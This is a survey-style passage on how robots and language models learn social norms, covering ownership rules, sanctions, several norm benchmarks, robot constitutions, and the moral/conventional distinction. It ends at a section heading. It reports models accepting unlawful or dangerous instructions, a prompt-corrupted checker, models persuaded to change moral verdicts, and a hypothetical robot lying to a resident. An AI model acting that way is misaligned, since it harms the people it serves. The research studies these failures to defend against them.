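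The values have names, so people can interpret the result more easily than an ordinary learned reward. But a weighted sum of rewards still can't depend on past events unless the state records them, so the consent norm would remain a problem. The weights also describe what one person cares about, not what the community demands of its members. For example, a robot could learn how much a driver values speed without learning that there is a speed limit.

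### A robot that learns who owns what

Correcting a robot gives it more information than only letting it watch. When a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and a person says "Don't, that's Casey's!", the robot can learn that it must not pick up this mug, that the mug belongs to Casey, and that a general rule links ownership to the prohibition. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) built a system that draws all three conclusions and ran it on a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot.

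The system stores prohibitions as rules, such as "throwing away is forbidden if anyone owns the object", and treats everything else as permitted. If someone forbids an action on one object, the system searches for a rule that covers this case, starting with a ban on the action for every object and adding conditions until the rule covers as few permitted cases as possible. If someone permits an action that a rule forbids, the system adds an exception to the rule. A person can also state a rule directly, and the system will narrow it if earlier examples contradict it, because people who say "Don't touch my stuff" may mean only while they are using it. The system doesn't broaden the rule to everybody's belongings, because people seldom speak more narrowly than they mean.

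The robot guesses owners from an object's position and color and from who touched it recently. It can also work backward from a prohibition by Bayes' rule:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) · P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a mug belongs to Casey, the only possible owner, and its only rule forbids throwing away owned things. If someone then stops it from throwing away the mug, the probability that Casey owns it rises to 1. If a second rule forbids throwing away red things, and the robot thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the mug is red, the prohibition has another possible explanation. P(forbidden) is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the probability that Casey owns the mug rises only to 0.3 / 0.65 ≈ 0.46.

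Sometimes a correction could mean either that the robot is wrong about who owns an object or that it has the wrong rule. Tan and colleagues' system uses a rough test to decide between the two. If more than 10% of people's instructions contradict its current rules, it looks for new ones. Otherwise it keeps the rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what.

In simulations with 20 colored blocks and three people, the system had to learn three rules: never throw away owned blocks, never pick up the second person's blocks, and never collect red ones. The table shows how often the learned rules were correct, depending on how many of the correct permissions the system was given as examples. A robot that assumed everything was permitted would have been right 58.3% of the time.

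| What the robot knew about owners | All permissions | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| certain | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| 40% to 80% certain | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |

With few or uncertain examples, the learned rules often differed considerably from the real ones, even when they gave the right verdicts. For example, a robot might spare the right blocks because of their location, then make mistakes once somebody moved them. In another test, people corrected the system while it tried to throw everything away. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that couldn't learn norms.

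Inferring owners from prohibitions did not improve the system's guesses about ownership. Accuracy was 90.4% without this step and 89.7% with it, but in that test the system learned the owners of the example blocks directly, so there was little left to infer.

A user stopped the real Baxter robot from throwing away a red object by saying it was theirs. The robot then left the other red objects alone too, correctly inferring that they belonged to the same user. When a second person told it to throw away one of the first user's objects, it refused, but it complied once that person claimed to be the sole owner. The system accepts ownership claims as fact without accounting for the speaker's reliability, so a thief could do the same. A robot in an office or a shared house would need to weigh such claims. The system also can't represent borrowing, which depends on time, and it learns only what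 the robot itself may do, so it can't learn from seeing one person take another's lunch.

### What behavior leaves out

Prohibited acts are rare, which limits what any robot can learn by watching. In a month on a ward, it might never see a nurse photograph a sleeping patient, which is a serious violation, or juggle oranges, which is harmless. Both acts would be missing from its record, with nothing to distinguish them. Arnold and colleagues add that norms exist partly so that people don't have to try out forbidden acts and see what happens.

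A robot can learn from a missing act if the person had a reason to do it. The nurse who goes the long way around the treatment room walks four extra steps each time, and a learner that knows the nurse is in a hurry can suspect a prohibition. Some methods use this idea by giving the learner the demonstrator's goal and having it look for constraints that would explain the detours. But they can detect only prohibitions that get in the way of something people visibly want. Nurses who have no wish to photograph patients would behave the same with or without a ban on it. Demonstrations labeled as unacceptable would fill part of the gap, and the program of Shah and colleagues can learn from these as well as from acceptable ones.

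The opposite problem is behavior that is common but wrong. If most staff on a ward skip washing their hands between patients, a robot that learns from the majority will skip it too. Olson, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argues that norm learners relying purely on observation have to "get lucky with ethical inputs", and proposes building in some basic moral norms. These norms would keep a robot from learning the worst behavior, but someone has to choose them and might leave out hand washing.

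By watching what people do, a robot can estimate a norm's prevalence, or how many people follow it, but it learns little about the norm's force, or how strongly people demand it of each other. Sanctions, the disapproving reactions people show toward a violation, provide some evidence of force. If someone hisses at a person talking in a library, the robot can infer that somebody demands quiet, and perhaps how strongly.

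A single sanction can outweigh many calls that nobody objects to as evidence of a norm against phone calls. Suppose that one call in ten draws a reaction if the norm exists, and one in a hundred does if it doesn't, because some people are irritable. A single reaction then multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 10, while a call that draws no reaction multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.99 ≈ 0.91. It therefore takes about 24 ignored calls to offset one reaction. A robot that only counted calls would see 25 people on the phone and conclude that calls are acceptable.

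Tan and colleagues note that researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact, have used sanctions to infer norms. The corrections that Baxter received from its users are sanctions too. But a single reaction doesn't show which behavior caused it. The hiss may be about the phone, the volume or the spot where the caller is standing, and the robot has to see several cases to tell these apart. Powerful people can also sanction harmless behavior, and victims of real violations may be too afraid to object. If a norm is so well established that nobody breaks it, there are no sanctions to see. Children learn norms despite these problems, but Malle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was no solid model of how people do it.

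A robot may infer the right rule without inferring its purpose. If every nurse on the ward calls a doctor before giving a painkiller, the demonstrations support "always call first" equally well whether the call protects patients from overdoses or only keeps the paperwork in order. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that approaches to machine ethics so far, whether logic-based or data-driven, have not dealt with this problem. Alcaraz tackles part of it with an algorithm that extracts from data the reasons a norm doesn't apply in a particular context, and the reasons that can bring it back into force. Such an algorithm could discover that nurses give the drug without calling when the phones are down and the dose is small, if the data include enough such cases.

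## Language models as a source of norm knowledge

A robot that learns norms by watching a hospital ward sees no one photograph a sleeping patient or juggle oranges, so it can't learn that the first is forbidden and the second merely unusual. A large language model, a program trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, can probably tell the difference because people write about many things they rarely do. They discuss patients' privacy, complain about rude guests and ask strangers for advice on etiquette. By querying such a model, a robot can get some idea of what people expect in almost any place it enters, before anyone has run a survey there. It can also send a picture of the room to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text.

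The most direct way researchers use language models for norm knowledge is to show or describe a scene and ask whether an action would be appropriate there. A robot can also ask a model for the norms of a context it has just recognized, or have the model compare a plan with written rules before the robot acts. If a large model is too slow, designers can train a smaller one on its answers. These methods work only if the model's norms match those of the people around the robot and the robot gets the relevant norm when it needs it.

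### Rules that no text contains

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether models can learn a norm that they could not have read about. Each test takes place in a grid world laid out as, for example, a café or a clothing store, with six to ten agents. A model controls a newcomer with two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community has one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as leaving by a certain door, lining up in a zigzag, or choosing a seat based on the color of one's shirt. Agents can break the norm, but those who do get a red X that everyone can see. The other agents follow scripts, and at least one of them breaks the norm so that the newcomer can learn from it.

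The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm, and at each step it writes down its current guess. The researchers then keep the last guess fixed and start new episodes, in which the shortest route always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success if the newcomer finishes both errands without a single violation. These are the results for the layout in which the newcomer had learned:

| Newcomer | Joint success | Errands completed |
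|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 100% |

The errands were easy, and GPT-5.6 Sol mostly followed the norm once it knew it, so most of the difficulty lay in finding the norm. The four smaller models reached 3.3% at most. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since. The human figure uses the best human result for each of 25 norms, so it shows that people can solve the task but overstates how well a typical person would do.

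The models' guesses about a norm improved most after the newcomer was punished for breaking it, less after it saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after it watched others behave correctly. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It then saw 173 moves that broke the guessed rule without a penalty. Every violation in NormGym is penalized, so one such move was enough to refute the guess, but the model kept it until its own move was punished. A care robot that learned this way would have to offend residents to learn their norms. Human participants reported relying either on watching others or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

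Training helped a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Its joint success rose from 0% to 13.7% when it was trained both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. The model still almost never revised a guess based on what others did.

Few norms on a real ward are completely arbitrary, so general knowledge would narrow down the options, which makes NormGym harder in that respect. But disapproval on a ward may come late, quietly or never, and this makes feedback harder to learn from there than in NormGym.

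### Norms that a model knows but doesn't apply

Most norms a household robot needs are familiar, and these pose a different difficulty. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on 550 simulated everyday scenes. For each scene, the model received a first-person picture, an ordinary goal and a list of possible actions, and had to return a plan. Every goal could be reached with or without breaking a norm. For example, a model that had to cross a road could use the crosswalk or walk straight across. The instructions never mentioned the norm.

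The plans reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. Compliance rose to 43.9% when the researchers added a broad reminder, such as "traffic rules", and to 63.8% when they stated the exact rule. The models stayed out of private rooms in 0.7% of the relevant trials without a hint, compared with 71.3% when they had the rule. They never returned a shared object or washed a used dish unprompted. Those two norms presumably require another action after the goal is met, so a planner that stops at the goal always breaks them. People might also disagree about whether a dish needs washing right away, but walking into private rooms is harder to excuse.

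To find out what kind of help a planner needs, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro six versions of the same scenes:

| Help given | Reached the goal | Followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
| none | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| broad category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% |
| description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| hint from a small trained model | 74.2% | 50.2% |

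Entries from NormBank, a database of 150,000 written norms, barely helped. A description of the relevant objects and their locations, with no norm in it, helped almost as much as the rule itself. The model therefore seems to have learned the norms but not to identify which features of a scene call for them. However, the people who wrote the descriptions had already picked out the features that mattered, which was itself a strong hint.

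NormPredictor, a small trained model, makes this selection automatically. From the picture and the goal, it writes a short note on the relevant evidence and a norm that may apply. It named the right norm in 67.3% of the scenes. When the researchers withheld the picture from NormPredictor, the planner's compliance fell to 36.7%, and the planner reached the goal in only 31.6% of scenes.

Even when given the exact rule, the three planners broke it in more than a third of trials. As the hints became more explicit, failures to recognize the norm fell from 47.3% of trials to 12.5%, but cases in which a planner sacrificed the goal to the norm, or the norm to the goal, rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. Knowing a norm doesn't give a language model a method for weighing it against a task, whereas the planners with weights and priorities have one.

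*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also points to trouble in applying norms. It has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 video clips, each filmed from a person's own viewpoint, and asks what that person should do next. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so the duty to help conflicts with the need to keep a safe distance. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right justification in 53.7% of cases, compared with 92.4% for people. More than 70% of the errors came from reasoning about norms, such as prioritizing the wrong one, and fewer than 25% from misperceiving the scene. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

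Looking things up did help when Rezaei and colleagues let a model consult similar examples from their own collection. The model's results improved by 10% on new clips and almost doubled on videos of robots. A solved example from a similar scene shows which details matter, whereas a planner given a general norm from NormBank has to work that out itself.

### A small model for quick encounters

Two people who meet in a narrow corridor settle who goes first within seconds, and a large language model is too slow to respond to each movement. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar encounter between a pedestrian and a vehicle as a computer game. Each player began with 50 points, lost points for every change of speed and earned another 50 for crossing first. A collision carried a heavy penalty for both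 players.

The researchers extracted three principles from 3,456 games between people. In good games, the outcome becomes predictable early, one player claims priority while the other yields, and both recognize who has the advantage. Without these principles, three of five language models increased the risk of collision without getting through first more often. A prompt that told the models to put safety first made them too cautious. With the principles in the prompt, three models had a lower risk of collision than people and still got through first about as often. A fourth got through first more often than people without a higher risk of collision. The fifth still yielded too often, but less often than with the other prompts.

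The researchers then trained a small, fast program to copy the decisions of one of these models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and had it play against people in real time. The combined score was 43% higher than when two people played each other, and the human partners did well too. Programs that only imitated the human games scored lower. The one trained only on the best games did worst of these, because those games included no recoveries from a bad start.

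This is good evidence that it helps to write down what people do implicitly before training a small model. It is less clear whether the three principles are norms, since they describe what earned points in games of about six seconds, and no player demanded that others follow them.

### Checking plans against written rules

Written rules can also serve as a filter. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, put a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English, before every request to a robot's model. They also used models to write the rules. A vision-language model proposed a dangerous change to an ordinary picture from a robot's camera, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and an image generator drew it. The vision-language model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene and rules against the bad ones,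 such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

A program merged the rules, leaving out those that overlapped or conflicted. A model then invented a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result, amended the rule to cover it, and repeated this several times. For example, a rule against ever injuring a human would prevent a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the model changed the rule to require minimizing harm.

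To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether instructions violated them and compared its answers with human judgments. With the best constitution, the answers matched in 84.3% of cases, averaged over two tests. In one test the model worked normally, and in the other a prompt told it to treat good as bad and bad as good, as if somebody had corrupted it.

| | Normal | Corrupted |
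|---|---|---|
| no constitution | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| best constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The rules therefore added about four points in ordinary use and made a large difference when the model's own judgment had gone wrong. Part of the second gain arises because the constitution changes the question from whether an instruction is undesirable to whether it breaks a rule. A rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" means the same thing whether or not the model is corrupted.

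Rules also introduced new mistakes. In a live demonstration, the checker flagged cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items, and cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. The researchers consider the banana case a failure of common sense and the egg case a moral question on which people disagree.

A filter also has to recognize when a rule applies. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) told models a robot's physical limits, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to the objects in a picture that it could handle. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. When they only had to identify the likely injury in a written scenario, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3%. Weight limits are not social norms, but a robot that must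 stay out of private rooms also has to recognize one from a picture. Smaller models, the kind that could run on the robot itself, generally scored lower on these tests.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's latest reasoning model for robots is better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. It stops a humanoid robot when someone comes close and resumes work once the area is clear. The accompanying benchmark, described in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), also measures whether a model refuses unsafe steps and asks a person when it is uncertain. However, the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), forbids customers to use the model for safety-critical work such as healthcare, so they could not use it to decide whether to hand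 out a painkiller.

### Whose expectations the model has learned

The norms in a language model's training text mostly concern how people should treat each other, and people don't always expect the same of a robot. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, repeated three studies with language models in place of the participants. In the first, people had watched videos of robots in awkward situations, such as knocking a box off a table, and rated what the robot should do next. GPT-4's ratings had an average correlation of 0.82 with theirs. In the second, on how desirable, intentional and surprising various acts were, the correlation was 0.83.

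The third study had measured how people's ratings changed when a robot performed an act instead of a human. No model reproduced these differences well. GPT-4 also rated most things more favorably than people did, and the version that could process images described fewer than half of the videos correctly. These models are old now, but the result suggests testing whether newer ones reproduce the differences. A robot nurse that uses a model to learn how a good nurse behaves may learn norms that patients would not accept from a robot.

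A model's answers also vary with the prompt. Wachowiak and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made the answers less like people's. In tests by Sermanet and colleagues, a one-line constitution amounting to "no rules" lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement with people from 83.6% to 64.8%, and one that left the decision to the model lowered it to 76.1%. These prompts differed in content as well as wording, so the results don't show how much rewording alone would matter. But a robot's designer has to choose a prompt, and that choice affects which acts the robot treats as acceptable.

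Language models learn prejudices along with norms from their training text. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tested models on robot tasks such as deciding how close to come to a person, whom to rescue and how to help at home. It found that models labeled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. They also accepted dangerous or unlawful instructions, including taking away someone's mobility aid. Better models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a designer has to test for each kind of prejudice because there is no list of the model's norms to check.

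Cultural bias is harder to notice because the answers look sensible to people who share the culture. Earlier research summarized by Wachowiak and colleagues found that models reproduce average human judgments well but capture little of how people differ, and that they lean toward the answers of certain countries, income groups and genders. In a care home where some residents avoid eggs on moral grounds and others eat them every morning, a single typical answer would be wrong for some of them.

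### Seeding an explicit norm base

A language model is quicker to consult than a survey and covers far more situations, but its norms are harder to inspect. With a survey, a designer can look up how many people said that visitors may use their phones on the ward. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state, from implicit norms, which are stored in the brain's connections and which people can only rationalize afterward. A language model's norms are mostly implicit in this sense, since they are spread over its weights. The model can give a reason for any answer, but that reason may not be what led to the answer.

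Norm bases and language models also differ in how they can be corrected. If a nurse objects to an entry in a norm base, someone can change that entry without changing the rest. A designer can add a correction to a model's prompt, but the models in NormAct often broke rules they had been given.

A language model's output can also be used to estimate uncertainty. The checker of Sermanet and colleagues computed a score from the probabilities of its answers, giving a 0% chance of a violation for cutting the banana in one demonstration and 92% for cutting a hand. But a single score, unlike a belief interval, doesn't show how much is still unknown for lack of evidence.

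These differences suggest that a model should draft the norms and people should correct them. Sermanet and colleagues propose part of this. They want people to review and adapt every generated constitution, since robots in a factory may have to freeze when somebody comes near, while robots in a hospital need to work close to people. They favor written rules because different models can then share one standard, small models may lack the knowledge, and people can read and change the text. But their rules record neither how strongly a community demands something nor how many of its members agree.

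A language model could add norms to the "starting norm base" that Malle and colleagues want to build from interviews and manuals. It would probably be most useful for prohibitions, which people forget to list and which carry over between places better than prescriptions do. Staff would still have to supply local prescriptions, such as whom to call before giving a drug.

The robot should then treat the model as one informant, however often it asks. Suppose a designer assigns the model a reliability of 0.5, and the model says that visitors may use their phones. The interval for "permitted" is then [0.5, 1]. If a nurse with a reliability of 0.9 says that phones are not allowed, Dempster's rule changes the interval to about [0.09, 0.18], so the nurse's answer outweighs the model's. But if the robot had asked the model ten times and counted each answer as separate evidence, its belief in "permitted"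 would have been 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999 before the nurse spoke and about 0.99 afterward.

The draft also has to be short enough for the staff to read. Repeated amendments had stretched the best constitution's 128 rules to almost 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. Another constitution had 32 rules and about 12,500 characters, and its average score was only two points lower.

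## Telling moral norms from conventions and etiquette

A norm base for a care home might contain "do not hit residents" and "do not eat with your fingers" as two prohibitions in the same format, but a robot has to treat them differently. If the manager says that everyone may eat with their fingers at tonight's barbecue, the robot should stop objecting to it, but it should still object to staff hitting residents even if the manager allows it. A robot that moves to a home where people usually eat by hand should drop the rule about fingers and keep the one about hitting. If it can't follow both rules, it should follow the one about hitting.

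Psychologists call the norm about hitting moral and the norm about fingers conventional. Etiquette is the part of convention that concerns manners.

### Turiel's account

Since the 1970s, the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and his followers have argued that ordinary people, including young children, draw this distinction themselves. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, summarize the account before criticizing it:

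| | Moral rule | Conventional rule |
|---|---|---|
| How serious is a violation? | typically more serious | typically less serious |
| Can an authority suspend the rule? | no | yes |
| Does it hold in other places and times? | yes | often not |
| What is wrong with breaking it? | it harms someone, violates their rights or is unjust | it breaks a local rule that helps people coordinate |

To test the account, researchers tell a child about someone who pushes another child off a swing or talks in class without being called on. They ask how bad this was, whether it would be all right if the teacher said there was no rule against it, whether the rule applies elsewhere, and why. The question about the teacher separates moral norms from conventions most clearly. An unprovoked punch hurts in every culture, as *Representations of moral violations* points out, so permission cannot make it harmless.

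The early studies found the two expected patterns of answers, and later studies found them in children as young as three and a half, in adults, in people of many nationalities and religions, and in children with autism, though not in psychopaths. Children also seem to act on the distinction. *Young children's behavioral and emotional responses to different social norms violations* describes an experiment by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012), in which three-year-olds protested equally strongly whether a member of their own group or an outsider harmed someone. When someone broke a simple game rule, the children protested more if the offender belonged to their group.

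If the four marks always occurred together, a designer could label each norm "moral" or "conventional", and the robot could infer the marks from the label.

### Cases where the marks come apart

Some critics found that people treat certain acts without a victim as moral wrongs. In a study by Haidt and colleagues (1993), poorer participants in Brazil and the United States thought it seriously wrong to clean a toilet with the national flag in private. Nisan (1987) found that children in traditional Arab villages in Israel mostly treated addressing a teacher by first name as a moral wrong. Nichols found that American children judged disgusting breaches of etiquette to be serious, wrong whatever an authority said, and wrong everywhere. College students also judged them serious and wrong whatever an authority said, but not wrong everywhere.

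Schein and Gray offer a possible reply to such cases in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, arguing that harm is something people perceive by degrees rather than an objective fact. If the people who condemned the flag-washer perceived harm in the act, their judgment is still consistent with a link between harm and morality. But a robot would then have to learn what the people around it perceive as harm, because looking for injuries would not be enough.

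Kelly and colleagues attacked from the other side, with acts that clearly hurt someone. They thought earlier researchers had used too narrow a range of harms, mostly things that happen in a schoolyard, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. In their online study, 1,635 adults each read two versions of one story and said whether the act was OK. In six of the nine sets of stories, the versions differed in whether the law or a superior prohibited the act:

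| Act | OK when not prohibited | OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| physical abuse in commando training | 58% | 9% |
| hitting | 52% | 14% |
| a teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| whipping | 22% | 6% |
| abuse of prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| hair pulling | 14% | 4% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that many people don't regard rules against harm as independent of authority. The drop from the first column to the second is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a teacher who spanks a pupil against orders also disobeys, and some people may have objected only to the disobedience. The first column matters more. In four of the six cases, most people condemned the act even when nothing prohibited it, as Turiel's account predicts. The commando trainees are the hardest case for his account, but many participants may have thought that nobody was wronged, because the abuse served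 a purpose or the trainees had accepted it by joining. Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza also criticized the study's argument, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*.

Evidence is mixed on whether people apply rules about harm to other times and places. Many more participants accepted the whipping of a drunken sailor when it happened 300 years ago than when it happened in 2004. But only 11% said slavery was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, compared with 7% for the American South. When a foreign culture ate dead relatives at a funeral, 74% said it was OK, compared with 56% when a group in Northern California did so. The order in which people read the two versions also affected answers to most of the stories, and Kelly and colleagues weren't sure why, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

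This makes it risky for a robot to rely on a single label such as "moral" or "conventional" for each norm. The label works for clear cases such as hitting someone for no reason, which are also the cases a robot most needs to get right. For other cases, designers would do better to record separately how serious a violation is, who can suspend the norm and where it applies. They could gather this information in the same surveys they use to collect the norms.

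### A strict dress code and a small lie

The standard norm formats leave most of this out. Malle and colleagues describe a norm by its community, context and action, by how strongly people demand it, and by how many follow it. Suppose a care home insists that residents wear a jacket at dinner. The staff send people back to their rooms for one every evening, and almost everyone complies. The staff also think it is wrong to lie to residents, but rarely object when a colleague tells a well-meant lie. A robot might learn these values on the scale from −1 to +1, where a minus sign marks a prohibition:

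| | Wear a jacket at dinner | Don't lie to residents |
|---|---|---|
| force | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| prevalence | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| who can suspend it | the manager | not the manager |
| where it holds | this dining room | everywhere |

The format does not include the last two rows. If a resident refuses to put on a jacket for dinner, the robot could change his mind by falsely telling him that his daughter is coming. A planner that uses the forces as weights compares a penalty of 0.4 for the lie with 0.9 for the missing jacket, so it lies. Most people would probably prefer that the robot let him eat without a jacket.

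The robot has read the staff correctly. Malle and colleagues proposed in 2019 to estimate a norm's force from how many people follow it, how forcefully people state it and how strongly they react to violations. By all three measures, the jacket matters more than the lie in this home. A designer could raise the weight of the lie by hand, but the number would then no longer reflect what the community demands.

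The next day the manager says that jackets are optional during the heat wave, and the robot correctly sets that norm's force to 0. If the manager then says that staff may tell residents whatever keeps them quiet, the same update also sets the other norm's force to 0. More data about the home wouldn't help, because the manager is entitled to change the jacket norm but not the other one. The format can express where a norm holds, and a designer can apply one everywhere by setting the community to "everyone" and leaving the context empty, but it has no entry for who can suspend the norm.

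### Moral axioms as a guard

Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, give a learner some norms that teaching cannot change. Olson's doctoral thesis, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), explains why with an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. Gullible Joe believes whatever his friends tell him. As a joke, they tell him that the moon is made of cheese, and it turns out that it is. Joe's belief is true only by luck, since he would have believed his friends even if they were wrong. A robot that takes all its norms from other people is also right only by luck, because it learns not to harm anyone if its teachers are kind but would learn the opposite from internet trolls. Joe could check his belief by examining the moon, but a robot has no sensor that detects whether an act is wrong.

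Olson therefore starts from moral axioms, very general norms that the program takes as given. The argument depends on some norms being true whatever anyone believes, which many philosophers deny. They can still accept the practical point that a learner without fixed norms will adopt whatever norms its teachers agree on.

The thesis uses seven axioms. Six are prohibitions, on harming, lying, unfairness, breaking agreements, restricting someone's freedom and preventing access to necessary resources. The seventh is a duty to help. To judge whether kicking a dog is permissible, the program works as follows:

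1. It imagines a situation in which someone kicks a dog.
2. It looks up what it knows about the world: a dog is an agent, and kicking an agent is a way of harming it.
3. It finds the axiom that harming an agent is forbidden.
4. It applies a rule of inheritance, by which a prohibition on a general act covers every more specific form of it, and concludes that kicking a dog is forbidden.

If the axioms settle the question, the program ignores what people have told it. Otherwise, it adopts the norm it has learned from their testimony.

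Olson tested this with a version of Turiel's task, using 109 different transgressions from earlier studies, 34 moral and 75 conventional. The program first learned the usual norms and got all 109 right, with or without axioms. It then learned from an "Inverted World", where people say that one should hit others, talk back to teachers and eat with one's fingers. This stands in for asking whether an act would be all right if an authority said so. A good learner should adopt the inverted conventions but still reject violence.

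| In the Inverted World | Without axioms | With axioms |
|---|---|---|
| judged correctly, based on a moral prohibition (27) | 0 | 27 |
| judged correctly, based on the duty to help (7) | 0 | 1 |
| inverted conventions learned (75) | 75 | 74 |

The program failed to learn only one convention, the one about talking back to teachers, because it found a connection between talking back and harm. The failures on helping have a logical cause. Whoever kicks a dog harms an agent, so a prohibition on harm also prohibits kicking a dog. But a person can fulfill a general duty to help without helping a particular injured man, so the general duty doesn't imply a duty to help him. The program's teachers can therefore still persuade it that one should not help the injured.

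The axiom about necessary resources could lead the program to reject the nursing home staff's norm of making troublesome residents wait for pain relief, provided the program classifies withholding a painkiller as preventing access. If the staff instead taught it that such residents deserve no help, it would probably accept that norm.

The test was also easier for the program than working on a hospital ward would be. Olson added 120 facts and 20 rules to its knowledge base and, where earlier studies disagreed about whether an act was moral or conventional, chose the label that agreed with the axioms. The axioms also do not allow for degrees, so when a surgeon must cut a patient to cure them, the program would treat the cut as both required and forbidden. Olson thinks such contradictions can be useful because they flag a dilemma that a person could then resolve. This works in an operating room,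 where surgeons are present, but a robot alone with a patient may have nobody to ask.

### Consent

The surgeon's case also involves consent. A patient who agrees to an injection makes it acceptable for a nurse to use the needle, and a manager can't agree on the patient's behalf. The person whom a moral norm protects can often suspend it, so the claim that nobody can is too strong. An unconditional axiom against harm ignores this, but Olson's format allows an axiom to have a context, so a designer could limit it to harm that the person has not agreed to.

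Olson's thesis implements a simple form of consent in SocialBot, a conversational program that stores its users' likes and dislikes. Before answering a question about someone, it checks whether that person lets it share the information with the asker. If it can't prove that they do, it answers, "Sorry, I can't say." Users can change their permissions in conversation at any time.

Permissions and prohibitions can overlap without either being simply an exception to the other. In one test dialogue, Plato tells SocialBot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says that it may share his juice preferences. The second statement covers a narrower topic but doesn't mention Socrates. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, Olson counts the cautious answer, "I can't say", as correct. SocialBot gave the correct answer in all 1,536 test dialogues.

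These dialogues were generated and covered only one act, sharing a preference, and each involved only one person's permission. A robot on a hospital ward would meet harder cases. A photograph of two patients needs the agreement of both, and a confused or frightened patient may say yes without really consenting.

### Language models and the distinction

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about both morals and manners, and when a model calls an act "wrong", the word may refer to either. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) examined 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They first found the attention heads that most affected each model's moral verdicts. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They then wrote new pairs of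 short phrases that differ in a moral standard or in another kind of standard, such as etiquette or prudence. Five annotators checked the sorting, and the researchers tested the heads on these pairs.

The attention heads contributed to moral and other normative verdicts to a similar degree. Their share of the effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other normative pairs, was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. The models could still usually identify which kind of norm applied. When a prompt asked what a case was "a matter of", they ranked the annotators' answer first 81% to 92% of the time. A robot that relies on such a model should therefore query it separately about what kind of norm an act breaks, and should be designed to handle some wrong answers.

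Naming a moral standard is still easier than keeping to it under pressure. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) tried to change the moral verdicts of vision-language models by altering the text or the picture, and persuasive text worked better. Verdicts on societal matters such as justice and authority changed most often, while those on personal and interpersonal cases, which typically involve concrete harm, changed less. Turiel counts injustice as a moral matter, so on his account the models changed some verdicts they should have kept. The experiment is close to Turiel's authority question but does not test it, because arguing that an act is right is different from permitting it.

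In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), people compared explanations by GPT-4 and by humans of why various acts, taken from research on moral and conventional transgressions, were or weren't morally wrong. The 286 US adults who took part rated GPT-4's explanations as better, according to PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*. However, participants couldn't test whether GPT-4 would judge an act the same way if a teacher or a manager allowed it, and a good explanation doesn't guarantee that it would.

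### Robots that cheat and robots that curse

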